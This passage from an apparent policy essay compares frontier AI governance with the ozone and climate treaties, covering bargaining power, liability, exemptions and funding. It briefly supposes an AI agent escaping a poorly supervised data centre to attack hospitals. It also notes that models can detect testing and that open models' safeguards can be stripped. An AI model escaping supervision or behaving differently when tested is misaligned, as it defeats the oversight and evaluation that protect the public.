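Less than an hour later, Donald Trump used the same comparison to dismiss both risks. He said that "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within twelve years now claimed that AI would kill everyone. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* traces the twelve-year figure to a 2018 UN report that estimated when the world might pass 1.5°C of warming and did not predict that everyone would die. Even if climate scientists had been wrong, that would be little evidence about AI's risks, because mostly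 different people study them. But negotiators can't ignore Trump's argument, because it is close to American policy. CSIS reports that, a year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had criticised concern about existential risk from AI alongside climate "catastrophism".

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. It borrowed only a way of gathering evidence, which leaves open who should pay for safety.

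Several scholars doubt that the comparison goes much further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and economic arrangements that addressed unequal costs. It argues that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar doubt about nuclear models, because countries have reached no consensus on AI risks, whereas the response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 was unified. It also describes proposals that combine lessons from several institutions, including the UN's climate panel. Chesterman is more pessimistic, pointing out that governments struggle to act on climate change even though it is slow and scientists largely agree about it, while AI changes quickly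 and there is no agreement about it.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticized both Trump and Guterres for pushing people to take sides. "The interesting debate is over what mechanisms actually provide that control," he wrote. Which mechanisms do so depends on features of each problem that a speaker can leave out.

### Ozone, climate and frontier AI side by side

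| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A few chemical makers and their customers | Nearly everyone, in very unequal amounts | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and people who misuse their models |
| Who suffers it | Everyone, with more skin cancer among light-skinned people | Everyone, but poorer and hotter countries most | Possibly everyone; countries with weak defences may recover more slowly |
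| Whether substitutes exist | Yes, for most uses within about a decade | Yes for most electricity; harder for steel, cement and aircraft | None for the newest abilities; older, tested models for many everyday uses |
| How compliance is measured | Tonnes made and traded, with air samples as a check | Tonnes of greenhouse gas, mostly estimated from fuel use | No agreed unit; training computation and test results are rough guides |
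| Who bears the cost | Makers and users; donors for developing states | Nearly every industry in every country | Frontier developers under narrow rules; also start-ups and ministries under broad ones |
| How fast the problem changes | Over decades | Over decades and centuries | Over months |

Frontier AI looks easier to control than climate because fewer actors are involved. Guterres said that the G20 causes 80 per cent of emissions and must take the lead, according to the Global Times' *UN chief calls for international cooperation, financial support for climate action* (2026). The G20 includes India, Indonesia and Brazil, so his demand applied to them as well as to the United States. A similar demand about frontier models would apply to few developing states other than China. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that AI involves many kinds of actors if it means everyone who uses or modifies a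 model, but only a few companies build the most capable ones.

Donors pay more readily for their own protection. Ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer mostly in people with light skin, so Americans and Europeans were partly protecting themselves when they paid to convert Indian factories. Climate damage is worst in poorer countries, which may be one reason donors have been slower to pay. AI looks more like ozone in this respect, because an AI agent that escapes from a poorly supervised data centre could break into a hospital in Ohio as easily as one in Lusaka.

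Substitutes for fossil fuels have improved since 1992. Guterres now calls renewables the cheapest source of new electricity "almost everywhere", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Outgoing UN chief makes final climate push at New York summit*. A Kenyan utility that builds a solar farm instead of a coal plant may therefore save money, although it still has to borrow to build it. In AI, a company cannot buy a harmless model with the same abilities as the newest one. But most clinics and farmers in developing states don't need the newest model, so a tested older one may be a good enough substitute.

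The comparison is weakest on measurement. The ozone fund could work out a price per tonne of CFC-11 because a tonne is the same everywhere, but there is no comparable unit for the danger an AI model poses. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a shared testing system, and warns that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves afterwards.

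Cost may explain why President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye sounded cautious about climate rules but keen on AI rules. At Guterres's climate meeting, he said that any proposal that ignored "social and economic realities" would fail. That same month he called a binding UN convention on AI long overdue. Türkiye burns a lot of coal and has no leading frontier developer, so a strict climate rule would cost it far more than a strict rule on frontier models. He may also have had other reasons, since Türkiye was about to host that year's climate talks.

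The last row is the hardest to deal with. The World Internet Conference paper notes that governments usually take years to negotiate rules, while AI developers release improvements monthly or even weekly. It adds that large language models went from basic dialogue to high-level reasoning in mathematics and programming in less than three years. The UN's climate panel takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. The AI panel is supposed to report every year, but its members still warned in July 2026 that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

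### What a refusal is worth

A state can ask others to pay it for joining a treaty only if its refusal would harm them. Suppose that complying with the ozone treaty would cost India $100 million, and that its refusal would do $500 million of damage elsewhere. Any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off. If Malawi refuses a rule on testing frontier models, it does almost no damage, because nobody there builds them, and complying would cost it almost nothing. Other states therefore have little reason to pay Malawi to comply, and whatever it gets will depend on generosity or on something else it can offer.

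China's and India's bargaining power in the ozone negotiations came from the refrigerators their citizens were expected to buy. By the same reasoning, a state's bargaining power over AI would depend on what it might build or host in ten years.

On that view, some developing states have more power than they seem to. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and other institutions estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a training run that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost about 44 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Companies in India, Indonesia and Brazil could afford that. The leading developers would have better models by then, but a model that could help someone design a virus today would be just as dangerous in three years.

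A small state could also serve companies that want to avoid the rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping by tonnage, partly because they make registration cheap and easy. But an AI haven would need many advanced chips, and the United States could refuse to license their export. Rich states would probably threaten such a haven before offering it money.

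Developing states have several other things that AI companies or rich governments want, the most important of which is access to their markets. India banned TikTok in 2020, when the app had roughly 200 million users there. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024, and X returned in October after it paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. An AI company would take similar threats seriously, because 50 million Indian subscribers paying 5 dollars a month would bring in 3 billion dollars a year.

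As a large customer for AI, India can make suppliers test their products before they enter its market. In the ozone negotiations, its position was different because it was asking other countries to pay it to give up a harmful product. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the Geneva summit that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach for now, which leaves what he called "national frameworks applied globally". Brazil and India are big enough to write rules that a company might apply elsewhere for convenience, but Malawi would have to act with other African states to have that influence.

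Minerals give developing states less bargaining power over AI than speeches suggest. The DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price roughly doubled that year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a longer ban would hurt electric car makers long before it slowed the training of an AI model. Gallium and germanium matter more for some kinds of chips, but China dominates their supply.

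A host government has more bargaining power over a data-centre company after the site is built than before. Before building, the company can choose Malaysia over Kenya. Once it has paid for land, cables and a power connection, it cannot move them, and the government can ask for better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in 1971, mainly from the experience of mining and oil companies. The shift is weaker in AI because much of the money goes on chips that become outdated within a few years, and the host needs the supplier's government to allow replacements. Few developing states have large sites yet. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association, told the Geneva summit that a tiny number of jurisdictions hold most AI infrastructure.

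Models that anyone can download also help Indonesia, because a supplier's threat to cut it off is weaker if Indonesian companies can already run something nearly as good. These models also make a state's refusal to adopt safety rules more dangerous to others, because someone in a state without rules can strip out a model's safeguards. However, Indonesia does not control the supply, and the Chinese and American companies that publish the best open models could stop doing so.

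Developing states can still give or withhold their consent. The Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the seats in the UN General Assembly, so it could pass a resolution on AI over American and European objections, but the resolution would not be binding. Chesterman thinks the best argument for including these states is that a regime has to be global to work, because companies and criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest. He also notes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If the same is true of frontier AI, consent will be easiest to get from the states least able to develop it, whose consent makes the least difference. Developing states' consent still matters to Norway, which wants an international institution, and to China, which claims to speak for the global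 South. It seems to matter much less to Trump, who told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### Whether anyone owes a debt for past AI

On climate, Guterres demanded that "polluters must pay", but he asked the countries that lead in AI to cooperate on safety (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). The difference is easy to justify because some of the carbon dioxide from a British factory of 1900 is still warming the planet, whereas most old AI models do nothing once their owners switch them off. Researchers can also estimate each country's total emissions. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since the industrial revolution, and India between 3 and 4 per cent.

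The comparison with environmental treaties partly holds. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, so any danger in them lasts. AI companies have also trained their models on text and pictures from all over the world, partly with labour from poor countries. TIME reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse. Kenya could reasonably use this to argue for better pay or a share of the profits, but it is a weak basis for a lighter safety standard, because low wages in 2022 do not make a Kenyan model any safer.

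Latecomers have a better argument if they claim unfair advantage rather than past damage. The first companies grew without safety rules and may now help write the rules their competitors must meet. India can demand help with the cost of testing on these grounds without showing that OpenAI's early models damaged it.

Capacity to reduce risk is a firmer basis for assigning safety duties than blame for creating it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on the climate principle of differentiated responsibilities to argue that duties should reflect what states can do, and that others should give special consideration to states with weaker starting positions. In climate talks, the states with the largest past emissions may not be the wealthiest today. In frontier AI, the companies that create the risk also have the money and engineers to reduce it. The Rio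 Declaration's two reasons for differentiated duties, contribution to the problem and capacity to address it, therefore mostly support the same conclusion, and negotiators could assign the duty without first agreeing on who was to blame in the past.

Liability for future accidents would be closer to the principle that "polluters must pay". Mia Mottley asked for something like this at Bridgetown. Liability would work only if investigators could trace a rogue agent to its maker. Chesterman argues for minimal transparency rules that would keep every AI system attributable to a person, company or state.

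### When lighter duties are too dangerous

Because emissions add up, exempting one polluter among many does little harm to the others. If twenty equal polluters agree to halve their emissions and one gets an exemption, the total falls to 52.5 per cent of its old level instead of 50.

A single accident with a frontier model could harm everyone, so exemptions affect the total risk differently than they do in environmental treaties. Suppose that twenty developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster if they test properly, and that their accidents are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent a year. If one developer gets an exemption and its own risk rises to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how exempting one developer out of twenty can raise the chance of a disaster by about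 two-fifths.

The World Internet Conference paper calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. It also proposes that duties vary with a country's development, technology and ability to govern. These positions are compatible because leading developers are also expected to assess the risks of frontier models, whichever country the developers are based in. Without that expectation, China could claim the lighter duties of a developing state for some of the most capable models.

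Lighter duties make more sense where the harm stays local. If Malawi lets its hospitals use a chatbot with less paperwork than Germany requires, Malawian patients bear the risk and Malawians can change the rule. The Founex secretariat made almost the same distinction in 1971, when it accepted different standards except where the damage concerned other countries.

Many developing states already have lighter duties in practice. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams et al.) recorded 76 cases between 2024 and 2026 in which a country's AI rules became more enforceable, and only nine were in the global South. A treaty that exempted these states from binding domestic rules would offer them little they don't already have.

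Giving developing states extra time to comply has similar limits. Ten extra years were tolerable for ozone because the chemicals did not become more destructive in the meantime. AI models went from simple conversation to advanced mathematics in less than a third of that time. Zambia could reasonably take five years to set up an AI regulator, but an Indian frontier developer could not safely wait that long to start testing whether its models can help people make biological weapons.

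### Three billion dollars in proportion

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. The 3 billion dollar target for the UN's AI capacity fund is about 0.4 per cent of that. This comparison makes the case of the fund's supporters look slightly stronger than it is, because the 725 billion includes things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies expect to earn their money back.

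Governments have set an annual climate funding goal a hundred times as large as the AI funding target. On 23 September 2026, Britain alone promised 330 million pounds (about 440 million dollars) to the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing states. That pledge equals about a seventh of the AI target.

Whether 3 billion dollars is enough depends on what the fund is for. The Zambian regulator in the earlier example, with twenty engineers, would cost 1.2 million dollars a year, so the fund could pay for a similar office in each of 100 countries for 25 years. The same money would buy only about 60,000 chips. The target is therefore generous for safety work but very small for computing power, and its supporters would make a stronger case if they said which they meant.

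A levy of 0.4 per cent on the four companies' investment would raise the whole sum each year, but the United States would have to agree to it. Mother Jones' *Climate visions clash at UN summit* (2026) reports that Trump claimed credit at the UN for stopping a carbon charge on international shipping and promised "no global taxes" while he was president. The World Internet Conference paper suggests development bonds, as well as debt relief for countries that meet AI capacity targets. A donor would then see results before forgiving any debt. Zambia, which defaulted in 2020, might find debt relief attractive, but it would still need money at the start to hire the engineers.

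### Which devices transfer to AI

The ozone fund's promise to pay agreed incremental costs could work for AI if negotiators first defined a specific task and its cost, such as setting up a national testing office or developing a set of medical AI tests in Chichewa. The fund's equal division of votes between rich and developing states would need little change. The ozone treaty's protection for states that receive too little help would also suit these tasks. If donors failed to pay for Zambia's regulator, for example, Zambia could open it late without penalty. This protection should not extend to a company that releases an untested frontier model.

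Members of the ozone treaty can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. This procedure is more valuable for AI than it was for refrigerators because AI changes faster. An AI treaty could use it to update computing thresholds and tests each year. India would want these votes to require a separate majority of developing states, a protection it has under the ozone rules, because a new threshold could suddenly cover an Indian company.

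Climate negotiators started with a broad framework convention and added protocols later, and AI negotiators could do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for an AI convention with nine possible protocols, covering benefit sharing as well as risks. This structure would let Kenya and the United States join the same treaty before they agreed on money. But the climate process was slow. Governments adopted the convention in 1992, and its first protocol took effect only in 2005. An AI convention would need a protocol on frontier models ready at the start, or within a year or two.

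The Paris Agreement relies mainly on targets that each country sets for itself. This approach suits rules for hospital chatbots and hiring software, where each country can decide how much risk to accept. It works poorly for frontier models because the company or country that chooses the weakest target determines how much danger everyone else faces.

Trade measures could carry over from environmental treaties to AI if they applied to the sale of models, which come from few suppliers, and not to the millions of goods made with the help of AI. Developing states would also accept them more easily if meeting the standard opened markets. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told Stokel-Walker that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable". The Bangalore recruitment company would gain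 that access only if the EU accepted a certificate issued in India.

Technology transfer is physically easier for AI than it was under the ozone treaty, because a developer can copy a model in hours, while a refrigerator factory needed new equipment. Guterres's fund could license a tested health chatbot and give it to every ministry that asked. But a leaked copy of one of the most capable models cannot be recalled, so a supplier would have good reason to offer Indonesia supervised access over the internet instead of a copy.
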